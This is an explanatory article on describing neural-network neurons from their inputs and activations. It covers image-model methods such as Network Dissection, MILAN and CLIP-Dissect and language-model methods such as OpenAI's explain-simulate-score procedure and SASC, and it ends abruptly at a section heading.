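# Describing Neurons from Their Inputs, and Using the Descriptions to Audit and Edit Models

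## What it means to describe a neuron from its inputs

Black-box neuron description means stating in words what one small part of a trained neural network responds to, using only the network's inputs and the numbers that part returns. It belongs to interpretability research, which tries to work out what trained networks have learned. Engineers choose the number of layers and how they connect, but training sets the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how the network behaves. Descriptions are needed because nobody writes down what each part of the trained network is for. Researchers want them out of scientific interest, and also to audit models by examining them for unwanted features or behaviour, and to edit models by altering selected parts to change their behaviour.

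### Neurons, activations and exemplars

In this task, a neuron is a function that takes an input to the network and returns one number, its activation. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for description methods, includes an artificial neuron that scores words between 0 and 1 for their connection with a hidden topic. "Car" and "bus" both get 0.98, "motorcycle" 0.95, "scooter" 0.54, "bicycle" 0.41 and "train" 0.13, while "boat", "airplane" and "cat" all get less than 0.01. Most readers will guess that the topic has to do with road vehicles, even without knowing how the scores are computed. That guess is a description, and the person, program or model that makes it is the interpreter. Here the interpreter was the language model GPT-4, which answered "ground transportation vehicles". This is close to the true topic, road transport, but it also covers trains, and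 "train" scored only 0.13.

The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) locates a language model's neurons in its feed-forward layers, which transform the model's internal representation of each word. A neuron's activation is act(*h* · *w*), where *h* is the list of numbers that reaches the layer and *w* is the neuron's own list of weights. The dot product *h* · *w* multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and act is a fixed nonlinear function applied to the sum. This calculation is simple, but *h* depends on every earlier layer, so the activation, as a function of the original text, is as complicated as the whole lower part of the network.

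A neuron in a language model returns a value for every token (a word or piece of a word), so getting "one number" for a whole text also requires choosing how to combine those values. *Explaining Black Box Text Modules in Natural Language with Language Models* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) suggests averaging them over the text, while *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) takes the maximum. A neuron that activates strongly on a single word of a long passage will look active if we take the maximum and nearly inactive if we take the average.

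To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers run a collection of images or texts, called a probing dataset, through the network and record the neuron's activations. The inputs, or parts of inputs, that activate the neuron most strongly are its exemplars. For instance, *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) uses the 15 images from a standard photograph collection that most strongly activate a neuron. Much of the work on describing neurons consists of looking at exemplars and saying what they have in common.

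The inputs that activate a neuron sometimes have little in common. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things, and Rott Shaham and colleagues imitate this with artificial neurons that detect, for example, either trains or musical instruments. Feldhus and Kopf trace polysemanticity to superposition, in which a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by storing each concept as a combination of several neurons. As a result, a single neuron takes part in many concepts. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a short, coherent description exists, which excludes polysemantic neurons.

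Researchers have tried two remedies. One is to split a neuron's description into parts. In *NeuronScope* (2026), one language model drafts a description and another splits it into several independent conditions for activation. The more widely adopted remedy is to describe units other than neurons. Researchers train another network, a sparse autoencoder, to re-express a layer's activations using a much larger set of units, only a few of which are active at any time. Each unit is called a sparse autoencoder feature, and researchers hope it stands for one concept. Like a neuron, a feature returns a number for each input, so the same description methods apply to it.

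This is why much of the literature uses the term "unit". *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit as any function that turns the network's input into a single number. This includes neurons, channels of image networks, sparse autoencoder features and directions (weighted combinations of neurons), but not larger parts that return more than one number, such as the attention heads that move information between words.

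### The task stated exactly

Oikarinen and colleagues also give the clearest statement of what a description is for. Write *f*ₖ(*x*) for the activation of unit *k* on input *x*. The goal is a human-interpretable approximation of the map

*x* → *f*ₖ(*x*).

Running a probing dataset *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ through the network produces a list of activations for unit *k*, *a*ₖ = (*f*ₖ(*x*₁), …, *f*ₖ(*x*ₙ)). An interpreter that works from a fixed dataset must use only this list and the dataset's inputs to infer how the unit behaves on every input it might receive.

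On this account, a good description tells the reader which inputs produce a high activation and which do not. "Vehicles" would cover all the high-scoring words in the example above, but it would also wrongly predict high scores for boats and aeroplanes. "Cars" is too narrow because it leaves out buses and motorcycles. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) give the strictest form of this requirement, which is that the neuron should activate on all and only the inputs that fit the description.

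Singh and colleagues look only for a short text that describes what produces a unit's strongest response, and they list the neglect of its other behaviour among their method's limitations. A reader therefore needs to know whether the label "road transport" means that the unit detects road vehicles or only that road vehicles produced its strongest responses. Even an accurate label usually omits gradations, such as the middling scores for scooters and bicycles.

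### What is black about the box

Singh and colleagues call a unit a black box when the interpreter can see only what goes into it and what comes out. The interpreter does not read the weights, follow the signal through the layers or compute gradients (the rates at which an output changes as the quantities it depends on change). In Rott Shaham and colleagues' software, the interpreter names a model, a layer and a unit, submits a list of images, and gets back the activations and copies of the images that show where the response was strongest.

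The term "black-box" can mislead, because people who write about AI audits use it differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) applies it to a whole AI system. An auditor with black-box access can send inputs to the system and study its outputs, as any user of a chat service can. An auditor with grey-box access also gets some internal information, such as the activations of inner neurons. An auditor with white-box access can see everything, including weights and gradients, and can retrain the model.

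A black-box description of a neuron requires at least grey-box access to the model that contains it, because someone has to record the neuron's activations. A chat interface isn't enough, since it returns only the model's text. This limits who can do the work on commercial systems. Casper and colleagues found that, as far as was publicly known in January 2024, most outside audits of the leading proprietary models had been limited to black-box access.

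Reading activations requires less access to a model than changing them. A company could in principle let outsiders submit texts and receive activations without releasing the weights, and that would be enough to write descriptions. Outsiders would also need some control over the model's internals to act on the descriptions by switching neurons off.

### Weights, circuits and effects

An alternative is to examine the neuron's weights directly. Avrahamy and colleagues do this for language models by multiplying a neuron's weight vector by the matrix that the model uses to turn internal vectors into scores for the words in its vocabulary. Neurons that represent one coherent concept tend to give a few words extreme scores and leave the rest near the average, a pattern known as high kurtosis. The method searches for directions close to the original weight vector that show this pattern more strongly.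 Each time it finds one, it masks the words with the extreme scores and searches again, which separates a neuron that mixes several concepts into more coherent components.

The search requires no input data, which is an advantage because any choice of data can bias the findings. In head-to-head comparisons, descriptions assembled from the components won two to three times as often as descriptions based on activations. This is a serious challenge to the black-box approach, with some qualifications. For their main tests, Avrahamy and colleagues sampled 100 neurons from each of two layers in two models, choosing layers whose weights align well with the vocabulary. To describe each component, they gave a language model its 50 top tokens and the texts that activated it most, so writing the descriptions did use input data. They also checked the components against the neuron's activations on newly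 written text. The technique also requires a vocabulary to project onto, which an ordinary image classifier lacks.

A circuit is a group of components that together carry out a task, such as working out which of two people in a sentence received a gift. Circuit tracing studies how these components pass information to one another, which a description of one neuron's inputs doesn't show. Feldhus and Kopf reported in 2025 that nobody had yet fully automated describing arbitrary circuits. *ADAG* (2026) attempts to automatically describe a related object, the attribution graph, which maps how parts of a model contribute to an output.

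One can also describe a neuron by its effect on the output. Oikarinen and colleagues write this as a different function, which gives the network's output when unit *k* is set to some value *z* and the other units in the layer are held as they are. The simplest such intervention is ablation, which sets the activation to zero or another fixed value, either to study the model's behavior or to change it. The two kinds of description may not agree, and Oikarinen and colleagues think an ideal account of a neuron would include both, possibly in different words. *ADAG* uses one set of instructions for describing the texts that activate a neuron and another for describing the continuations that the neuron promotes or suppresses.

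### A step that larger procedures call

Neuron description works like a subroutine, a self-contained piece of a program that other pieces can call. A subroutine is reusable because its inputs and outputs have a fixed form, so other code can use it without depending on how it works inside. Neuron description takes a unit as input and returns a text. A procedure that describes a whole layer can call it once for each unit, and a procedure that looks for a particular feature can call it and then search the results.

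Schwettmann and colleagues wrote in 2023 that almost every existing method of automated interpretation uses black-box description, either as a subroutine or as its only operation. A year later, Rott Shaham and colleagues called it a widely studied subroutine with a variety of auditing and editing applications, and cited three earlier works in support. The two papers should not count as independent evidence, because they share several authors and both use the claim to explain why their own project matters. Neither surveys the field, but other work gives the claim some support. Oikarinen and colleagues fitted the evaluations from 19 studies of image and language models into a framework that needs only a unit's activations and a record of which inputs match the description. More recently, *NeuronScope* and *ADAG*, which have quite different aims, begin their prompts for a description with the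 same two sentences of instructions. The "almost every" claim was about methods in 2023, and methods that start from weights are now partial exceptions to it.

Spurious features, which go with the right answer in the training data but not in general, give the clearest example of how descriptions are used for auditing and editing. Suppose a classifier has learned to recognise a breed of dog partly by the background that breed usually appears against. An auditor who has a description of each neuron can look for those that mention backgrounds. An editor can then remove those neurons, or retrain the last step of the classifier without them. Both work from a short description, without the exemplars, the near misses or the inputs that nobody tried, unless someone has arranged to pass them along. If the description is wrong, they act on the wrong neuron.

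### Reasons for the approach, and its price

Ignoring the mechanism lets researchers apply the same method to systems that work in different ways, which is a large practical advantage. Rott Shaham and colleagues apply one interface to three image networks with different designs and training objectives. Singh and colleagues apply a single procedure to parts of the language model BERT and to statistical models that predict how small regions of the human brain respond to language.

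The approach also scales. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* pointed out in 2023 that manual inspection is impractical for models with billions of weights. OpenAI released machine-written descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in the language model GPT-2, though it conceded that most of them scored poorly. The research group EleutherAI later estimated that describing 1.5 million sparse autoencoder features of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1, compared with roughly $200,000 with earlier methods.

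Finally, people can search written descriptions. They can use a list of them to find which neurons in a layer respond to forested backgrounds, for example, while they can get few such answers directly from a table of a million activations.

The text summarises only part of the unit's behaviour, on the inputs that somebody happened to try. If those inputs include no mathematics, for example, the method is unlikely to identify a unit that detects mathematics. Singh and colleagues measured the effect of the choice of inputs using 54 artificial units whose correct descriptions they knew. Their method recovered 88% of the descriptions when it drew its phrases from a relevant body of text, but 67% when it drew them from a collection picked at random from the other topics.

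Even with broad data, a general description can miss a unit's exceptions. Schwettmann and colleagues built artificial functions, some of which return the capital of any country except those in one region. They found that language models' descriptions tended to capture the overall rule but miss such local details. OpenAI warned that even its high-scoring descriptions may fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, because they describe a correlation between inputs and activations rather than the mechanism behind it.

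An auditor cannot tell from the descriptions alone why they omit something. If none of a model's descriptions mentions race, for example, it may be because no unit responds to race, because the probing dataset contained nothing about race for units to respond to, or because a unit did respond, but too weakly for those inputs to be among its exemplars.

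## Describing image-model neurons from the inputs that activate them most

Researchers first automated neuron description for image classifiers. Most of their methods work in one pass, in which the interpreter describes the images that activate a neuron most but does not test the description on new images.

### From activation maps to exemplars

Much of this work concerns convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter produces an activation map, a grid with one number for each position, and researchers usually treat the whole filter as one neuron. The map shows only roughly where in the image the neuron responded. In the later layers of a typical network, a 7-by-7 map covers an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

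Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) set out steps in *Network Dissection* that later methods adapted. They record a neuron's activation at every position of every image and find the threshold that only the top 0.5% of these values exceed. They then use interpolation to enlarge each image's activation map to the size of the image, and mark the pixels where the map reaches the threshold. The resulting mask shows where the neuron fired.

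A threshold simplifies the later steps, but it discards most of the information about the neuron's behaviour. A pixel just above the threshold counts as much as the strongest response in the dataset, and anything below the threshold is treated as no response.

### Matching masks to a labelled list

Bau and colleagues named the masks using Broden, a dataset they assembled from several image collections in which people had already outlined and named things. It covers 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, materials, textures, colours and scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but texture and scene labels apply to whole images.

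Network Dissection compares a neuron's masks with the labelled regions for every concept, and picks the concept with the highest intersection over union (IoU):

IoU(*k*, *c*) = Σₓ |*M*ₖ(*x*) ∩ *L*_c(*x*)| / Σₓ |*M*ₖ(*x*) ∪ *L*_c(*x*)|

Here *M*ₖ(*x*) is the set of pixels in image *x* where neuron *k* fired, and *L*_c(*x*) is the set of pixels labeled *c*. The numerator is the number of pixels in both sets, and the denominator is the number in at least one.

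Suppose a neuron's masks cover 200,000 pixels across the dataset, the label "lamp" covers 300,000, and 100,000 pixels belong to both. The union contains 200,000 + 300,000 − 100,000 = 400,000 pixels, so the IoU is 0.25. Suppose also that the label "bedroom" covers 5,000,000 pixels, 180,000 of which are in the neuron's masks. The overlap is larger than for "lamp", but the IoU is only 180,000 / 5,020,000, or about 0.036. "Lamp" scores higher because "bedroom" covers a large area where the neuron is inactive.

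Bau and colleagues call a neuron a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04, which is a lenient threshold. With the numbers above, the neuron would count as a "lamp" detector with an overlap of about 19,000 pixels, less than a tenth of the area where it fired. They found that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors in each network but not how the networks ranked. This supports using the method to compare networks, but gives less support for relying on the label of a single neuron.

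They also asked crowd workers whether the labels described most of the highlighted patches in a neuron's top 15 images, testing only neurons that people had found interpretable. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, the workers accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of the human ones. Broden's colours and textures were a poor match for what the early neurons detect.

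Another experiment tested whether it makes sense to name single neurons. Bau and colleagues used a rotation to replace the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer with random mixtures of those units. A matching change in the next layer could undo the rotation exactly, so the network would classify images as well as before, but the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. At least in this network, the original neurons matched nameable concepts far more often than random mixtures did.

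Network Dissection can only find concepts that Broden contains. If a neuron detects a concept missing from Broden, the neuron will get a low score or the name of an overlapping concept, even if a person would easily recognize what it detects.

### Combining concepts with logic

This procedure labeled one neuron in a scene classifier "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) found a longer description with an IoU of 0.17. That description includes "bullring", "pitch", "volleyball court", "baseball field", "tennis court" and several similar terms, and excludes "football field" and "railing". The neuron responds to sports fields in general, except football fields.

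Mu and Andreas keep the masks, the Broden labels and the IoU score, but allow descriptions that combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT. There are too many possible formulas to try them all, so they use beam search. They start with single concepts and keep the ten with the highest IoU. They then extend each of these with one more concept in every permitted way, score the results and keep the best ten, repeating this until the formulas reach a maximum length.

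Mean IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. This increase alone is weak evidence that neurons compute logical combinations, because a search that allows long formulas can still return a short one, so the score should hardly ever fall. Mu and Andreas therefore inspected 128 neurons by hand. They judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% were polysemantic. Ten of the meaningful neurons detected a narrower version of a Broden concept, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

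For 28 other neurons, the images had an obvious connection even though the words in the formula did not. The formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" belonged to a neuron that detects vertical rails, which have no label in Broden. Such a description may predict the neuron's activity fairly well and still mislead anyone who reads it without the exemplars. For example, someone searching the descriptions for "rails" would not find this neuron.

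The method also works on text if the concepts are properties of words and sentences. Mu and Andreas applied it to a model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Several neurons responded to crude cues, such as the word "man" appearing in the first sentence but not in the second.

Beam search can discard a formula that would have led to the best one. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) replaces beam search with a search that is guaranteed to find the formula with the highest IoU, though that formula can still use only the labelled concepts.

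### MILAN and free-text descriptions

To get away from fixed lists, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, trained a model to write descriptions in ordinary English. They named the method MILAN, for mutual-information-guided linguistic annotation of neurons. It starts by defining the exemplar set of neuron *i* as

*E*ᵢ = {*x* : *f*ᵢ(*x*) > *η*ᵢ},

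where *f*ᵢ(*x*) is the neuron's activation on an image patch *x* and *η*ᵢ is a threshold. The full set would include every possible patch that activates the neuron, which is far too many to collect. In practice, Hernandez and colleagues keep the 15 images from the probing dataset with the highest activations, and set *η*ᵢ at the 99th percentile of the neuron's activations to draw the masks.

The obvious next step would be to ask which description *d* a person would most likely give for these regions, a probability written *p*(*d* | *E*). But people give vague descriptions such as "animals" for a great many neurons, so this rule tends to favour them. MILAN corrects for this with *p*(*d*), the probability that a person would use the description for any neuron at all. The method looks for the description with the highest value of

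log *p*(*d* | *E*) − *λ* log *p*(*d*).

With *λ* = 1, this is the pointwise mutual information between the description and the exemplars, which measures how much more likely the description becomes given the images. The second term adds more to the score of a rare phrase than to that of a common one, because a rare phrase has a lower *p*(*d*).

For example, suppose "animals" has a probability of 0.05 given the exemplars and 0.02 in general, while "dog noses" has a probability of 0.03 given the exemplars and 0.0001 in general. "Animals" is more likely given the exemplars. But with *λ* = 0.2 and natural logarithms, "animals" scores −3.00 + 0.78 = −2.22 and "dog noses" scores −3.51 + 1.84 = −1.67, so the more specific phrase has the higher score.

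Hernandez and colleagues set *λ* at 0.2 because the full subtraction produced clumsy English by penalising common words such as "the" and rewarding phrases simply for being unusual. They also use the formula only to rerank likely descriptions, which they find with a beam search of size 50 under *p*(*d* | *E*).

Hernandez and colleagues estimated *p*(*d* | *E*) with an image-captioning network, which they adapted to take 15 images at once and to draw its visual information mainly from the masked regions. They estimated *p*(*d*) with a small language model trained only on the text of the descriptions.

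To collect training data, Hernandez and colleagues took about 20,000 units from seven networks, including classifiers, image generators and a vision transformer (which processes an image as a sequence of patches). They showed each unit's exemplars to three crowd workers, who each described in one sentence what the highlighted regions contained. The workers wrote about 60,000 descriptions, including "whiskers of animals and flowers" and "objects that are in pairs".

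To test the method, they trained it with one network left out and compared its descriptions of that network's neurons with the crowd workers' descriptions. They measured agreement with BERTScore, which uses a language model to judge how similar two texts are. They separately reported how well the workers agreed with each other, which the table also includes. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs sorted mainly by object, and Places365 is a collection of scenes.

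| Network and training data | Compositional Explanations | Network Dissection | Captioning model alone | MILAN | Workers with one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | .01 | .24 | .34 | .38 | .25 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | .02 | .21 | .31 | .37 | .27 |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | .01 | .25 | .27 | .35 | .21 |
| ResNet152, Places365 | .03 | .22 | .30 | .31 | .17 |

MILAN scored highest on all four networks, and subtracting log *p*(*d*) improved on the captioning model by .01 to .08. The comparison favours MILAN, though, because it was trained on the same kind of sentences that served as the correct answers. Compositional Explanations produces formulas, which barely resemble English sentences even when accurate. Hernandez and colleagues also point out that Compositional Explanations used a smaller vocabulary than their version of Network Dissection.

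MILAN agreed with the workers more than they agreed with one another, most likely because it learned their most typical phrasing. Across the tests, its descriptions averaged 2.7 words, compared with 4.5 for the workers, and it used about 1,000 different words, compared with their 4,600. A short, typical phrase can resemble each of three different descriptions more closely than they resemble each other.

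More importantly, the score measures agreement with people who looked at the same 15 images, not whether the description fits the neuron's other activations. If those images are misleading, MILAN and the workers may make the same mistake. Hernandez and colleagues present the scores as a sanity check and say they are not direct evidence that the method is reliable.

To be useful on new models, MILAN must also work on networks that its annotators never saw. It scored .28 when trained on AlexNet and tested on ResNet152, .35 in the other direction, and .34 when trained on convolutional networks and tested on the vision transformer. Scores for held-out neurons from networks in the training data ranged from .28 to .52, so changing the architecture lowered scores only to a limited extent. The lowest score, .27, came from training on image generators and testing on classifiers.

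Hernandez and colleagues show three ways the descriptions fail. MILAN sometimes names the wrong thing, as when it wrote "noodle dishes" for a neuron whose exemplars included brass instruments. Sometimes it is too vague, as when it wrote "similar color patterns" for a neuron that people labelled "sea life". It can also describe what surrounds the highlighted regions. Where people wrote "the crowd", MILAN wrote "athletes", presumably because the crowds were watching sport.

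These errors would affect searches of the descriptions in different ways. A search for "athletes" would return a neuron that responds to spectators, a mistake that anyone who looked at the exemplars would notice. A search for "fish" would miss the sea-life neuron, and nothing in the results would reveal the omission. Hernandez and colleagues nevertheless used the descriptions to compare the importance of different kinds of neurons, to look for face detectors, and to remove neurons that respond to written text.

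### Borrowing labels from an image-text model

MILAN still needed tens of thousands of human descriptions. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) avoided collecting any by using CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained on pairs of images and captions. CLIP turns an image or text into a list of numbers, and its training makes the lists for an image and its caption similar. The dot product of an image's list and a text's list therefore measures how well the text fits the image.

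The method takes *N* unlabeled images and *M* candidate words. It builds a table with a row for each image and a column for each word, where each entry is CLIP's score for that pair. It then runs the same images through the network under study and records the neuron's average activation on each one. Finally, it picks the word whose column best matches the neuron's list of activations. For example, "tiger" would suit a neuron that is active on the images that CLIP scores highly for "tiger".

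The results depend heavily on how one measures the match. Cosine similarity, a standard way of comparing two lists of numbers, performed poorly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron. Oikarinen and Weng instead use a score of the same form as MILAN's,

log *p*(*t* | *B*) − *λ* log *p*(*t*),

where *t* is a word and *B* is the set of images that activate the neuron most. They soften the boundary of *B* by giving each image *x* a probability *b*(*x*) of belonging to it. The image then multiplies the first probability by 1 + *b*(*x*)(*p*(*t* | *x*) − 1). An image that certainly belongs to *B* contributes *p*(*t* | *x*), and one that certainly does not contributes 1, which has no effect.

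Each neuron in a classifier's final layer stands for a known class, so its label can be checked against the class name. Oikarinen and Weng did this for a ResNet-50 classifier, using a text-similarity score. CLIP-Dissect scored .53 with labels drawn from a list of 20,000 common English words, compared with .30 for Network Dissection and .28 for MILAN. Its score rose to .97 when the list contained the class names instead, and fell to .37 when they kept the common words but took the probing images from CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny pictures.

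The vocabulary and images therefore affected the labels as much as the method did. In a cleaner comparison, CLIP-Dissect and Network Dissection used the same images and concept list to label neurons in a network trained to recognise places. CLIP-Dissect found the exact class name for 58% of the neurons and Network Dissection for 44%, although only Network Dissection used the human labels.

Final-layer neurons are easy to label because training makes each one represent a named category. For a broader check, Oikarinen and Weng asked people to assess the labels of 500 randomly chosen neurons, and they judged 65.5% a good match on average. The method labelled every neuron in five layers of ResNet-50 in four minutes.

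In exchange for this convenience, CLIP-Dissect discards the masks. It averages each activation map into one number, and CLIP scores each image as a whole. If a neuron responds to spider webs and most of the webs in the dataset have spiders in them, the method has little evidence for choosing between "web" and "spider".

### One-pass labelling in 2025 and 2026

Network Dissection and MILAN now serve mainly as baselines. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared the main methods by how well a neuron's activations correlated with the presence of the described concept across a whole set of images. An image-text model estimated which images contained each concept. On ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect scored .19, Network Dissection .12 and MILAN .09, although MILAN had beaten Network Dissection when descriptions were compared with human wording.

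Linear Explanations scored highest, at .24. It describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", but this comparison allowed it only one concept. Oikarinen and colleagues think it led because it fits the neuron's entire range of activations, whereas methods that use only the top images often give descriptions too narrow to cover weaker responses. It also led in a study where crowd workers marked which images contained the concept, with an average correlation of .19, compared with .16 for CLIP-Dissect and about .12 for three other methods.

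Oikarinen and Weng developed both of the leading methods and also took part in the comparison, so the results call for some caution. The study covered late layers of two ImageNet classifiers, and Broden lacks the animal species needed there. Even the best method's correlations are low, so a single concept leaves most of a typical neuron's behaviour unexplained.

Newer one-pass methods replace MILAN's specially trained captioner with general-purpose models. In Describe-and-Dissect, for example, one model captions the parts of images that activate a neuron most strongly, and a language model condenses the captions into a label. In another common arrangement, a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, proposes labels from the exemplars, and a model like CLIP selects among those labels.

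Even with better models, a description can name the wrong one of two things that often appear together. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) discusses a sparse autoencoder feature that responds to spider webs. Older methods labeled it "spider" or "garden spider" because nearly all of its top images contained a spider, but the image with the fifth-highest activation showed a web with no spider.

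To fix this, they pair each exemplar with a similar image that activates the neuron less than average. They give both sets to the vision-language model and ask what appears only in the exemplars. For the selection step, they take CLIP's list of numbers for each exemplar and subtract the part it shares with the paired image's list. If both images show a cat but only the exemplar shows a carton, this removes much of "cat" and leaves "carton".

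To test the labels, they generated pictures from each one and measured how strongly the neuron responded. Averaged over four sets of units, pictures from their labels produced activations 6% higher than pictures from CLIP-Dissect's. The method also corrected the spider label to "spider web". But subtraction can remove too much. For a feature that responds to elephants, the paired images showed other animals from the same habitat, so the method suppressed what the animals had in common and chose "elephant tree", a plant. Subtracting half as much gave the right label.

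Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, restore information about where the neuron responded by cropping each exemplar to that region. They group the crops and use CLIP to label each group separately, so a polysemantic neuron can have several descriptions. They then generate images from each label and drop the labels whose images fail to activate the neuron. On ResNet-50, their labels activated the neuron 86% of the time, against 58% for CLIP-Dissect and 46% for MILAN. Part of this lead comes from filtering the labels with the same kind of test that produces the score.

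Other methods use the results of such tests to choose the next description to try. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) has a language model propose a concept, generates images of it, records the activations, and has the language model propose another concept based on the scores, usually for ten rounds. Its labels separated generated images of the concept from other images better than those of three one-pass methods on all six networks tested. Its advantage was less consistent on real images, where Describe-and-Dissect's labels correlated better with the neurons' activations on both networks trained to recognise places.

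Simple one-pass labelling is still used. *Through the LENS* (2026), which splits the internal representations of vision-language models into components, labels each component with a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The model receives the image crops and text snippets that best represent the component, each with an importance score, and must give one concise description of the pattern they share. If the examples look like noise, it is instructed to summarise whatever pattern it can infer. It has no option to report that it found nothing, so a component without a clear pattern still gets a description. Ji and colleagues instead leave a neuron unlabelled if its strongest responses barely stand out from its usual ones.

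## Describing language-model neurons with another language model

The image methods needed a captioning network or a model like CLIP to connect pictures to words. A language model's inputs are already words, so a second language model can read them alongside the activations and write the description. In May 2023 OpenAI did this for every feed-forward neuron in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of its 2019 model, and used GPT-4 to score the results. Much of the later work keeps OpenAI's three steps of explaining, simulating and scoring.

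### Explain, simulate, score

*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) details OpenAI's procedure. OpenAI ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, it kept the five excerpts containing the highest activations. GPT-4 received these excerpts as a long list of tokens, each with its activation rescaled to run from 0 to 10, and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to.

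In the second step, GPT-4 received only the description and some new excerpts, and predicted the neuron's activation on each token. A model used this way is called a simulator. As Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, the prediction is an average of the numbers from 0 to 10, weighted by the probability the simulator gives each. If it gives 8 a probability of 60% and 9 a probability of 40%, the prediction is 8.4.

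The score is the Pearson correlation between the recorded activations *a* and the simulated ones *s*:

*r* = Σ(*a*ᵢ − *ā*)(*s*ᵢ − *s̄*) / √(Σ(*a*ᵢ − *ā*)² · Σ(*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)²)

It equals 1 when the two rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when they have no linear relationship. The table gives made-up activations for one short sentence and the predictions a simulator might make from two rival descriptions.

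| Token | Recorded activation | Predicted from "words about law courts" | Predicted from "occupations" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| judge | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| closed | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| case | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| early | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The recorded activations and the predictions from "words about law courts" both average 3. The formula gives these predictions a score of 83 / √(92 × 80), or about 0.97. For "occupations" it gives 45 / √(92 × 67.5), or about 0.57. The predictions from "occupations" miss the neuron's strongest response but still get a middling score, because they are accurate for "judge" and for the words that leave the neuron inactive. Halving all the predictions would not change either score, since correlation does not depend on scale.

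The score depends on the simulator as well as the description. A correct description will score poorly if the simulator cannot apply it, and Feldhus and Kopf point out that a high score may reflect the simulator's own ability to spot patterns. The choice of excerpts also affects the score, because the usual mix of top-activating and random text gives strong responses far more weight than they have in ordinary text.

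### What OpenAI found in GPT-2 XL

Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 descriptions scored at least 0.8. Choi and colleagues report an average score of 0.151. The best-described neurons were mostly in the early layers, and OpenAI said most of them were not very interesting. GPT-4's descriptions were worse than those written by people. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* later found high error rates even among the most confident descriptions.

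These figures are from 2023, and OpenAI had already found ways to raise them. Scores improved when more capable models wrote the descriptions, and when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its description based on the activations they produced. But the technique worked less well on larger models, possibly because their later layers are harder to describe. Lee and colleagues attribute the low scores partly to neurons that have no simple function and partly to the method's failure to find functions that exist, but the score does not distinguish between these causes.

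### SASC and text written to order

In 2023, Singh and colleagues proposed a black-box method called SASC (Summarize and Score). It tests a description by generating new text and recording the unit's response, so it doesn't need a simulator.

SASC first splits a body of text into three-word phrases and records the unit's response to each. It takes the 50 phrases with the strongest responses, picks 30 at random, and has a language model summarise what those 30 have in common. The random choice keeps the summary from depending too heavily on the top phrases. SASC repeats the sampling and summarising to get five candidate descriptions.

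For each candidate, the language model then writes ten sentences that fit the description and ten that do not. The candidate's score is

E[*f*(Text⁺) − *f*(Text⁻)] / σ_f,

where *f* is the unit's response, Text⁺ is the text that fits, Text⁻ is the text that does not, and σ_f is the standard deviation of the unit's responses to the original phrases. If fitting sentences average 5, the others average 2, and σ_f is 1.5, the score is 2. SASC returns the candidate with the highest score.

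On the 54 artificial units, the scoring step raised the share of correct descriptions from 75% to 88%. When Singh and colleagues added heavy random noise to the responses in the first step, 68% of descriptions were correct with scoring and 46% without it. Descriptions with higher scores were also more likely to be correct, so the score gives some guidance about which ones to trust. The remaining errors were often close to correct, such as "negative language and criticism" for "derogatory", but SASC also gave the description "language" for a unit that detects ungrammatical text. Three-word phrases may be too short to show some patterns.

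Real units have no known correct descriptions, so Singh and colleagues compared SASC's descriptions with 31 that people had written for units derived from BERT. SASC's description scored higher in 61% of cases, and its descriptions averaged 1.6, compared with 1.0 for the human ones. The comparison favours SASC, since it chooses its descriptions to maximise this score and the people did not. Some of the human descriptions, such as "repetitive structure detector", also give a language model little information for writing matching sentences, even if they are accurate.

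Singh and colleagues also checked whether the descriptions fit the tasks the units were used for. They trained simple classifiers on the BERT units and read the descriptions of the 25 most heavily weighted ones. For sorting news headlines by topic, 96% of the descriptions were relevant to the task, but for recognising emotions in tweets, only 35% were. The second figure could be low because the descriptions are wrong or because the classifier relies on units with no obvious connection to emotion.

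### Shorter prompts and trained describers

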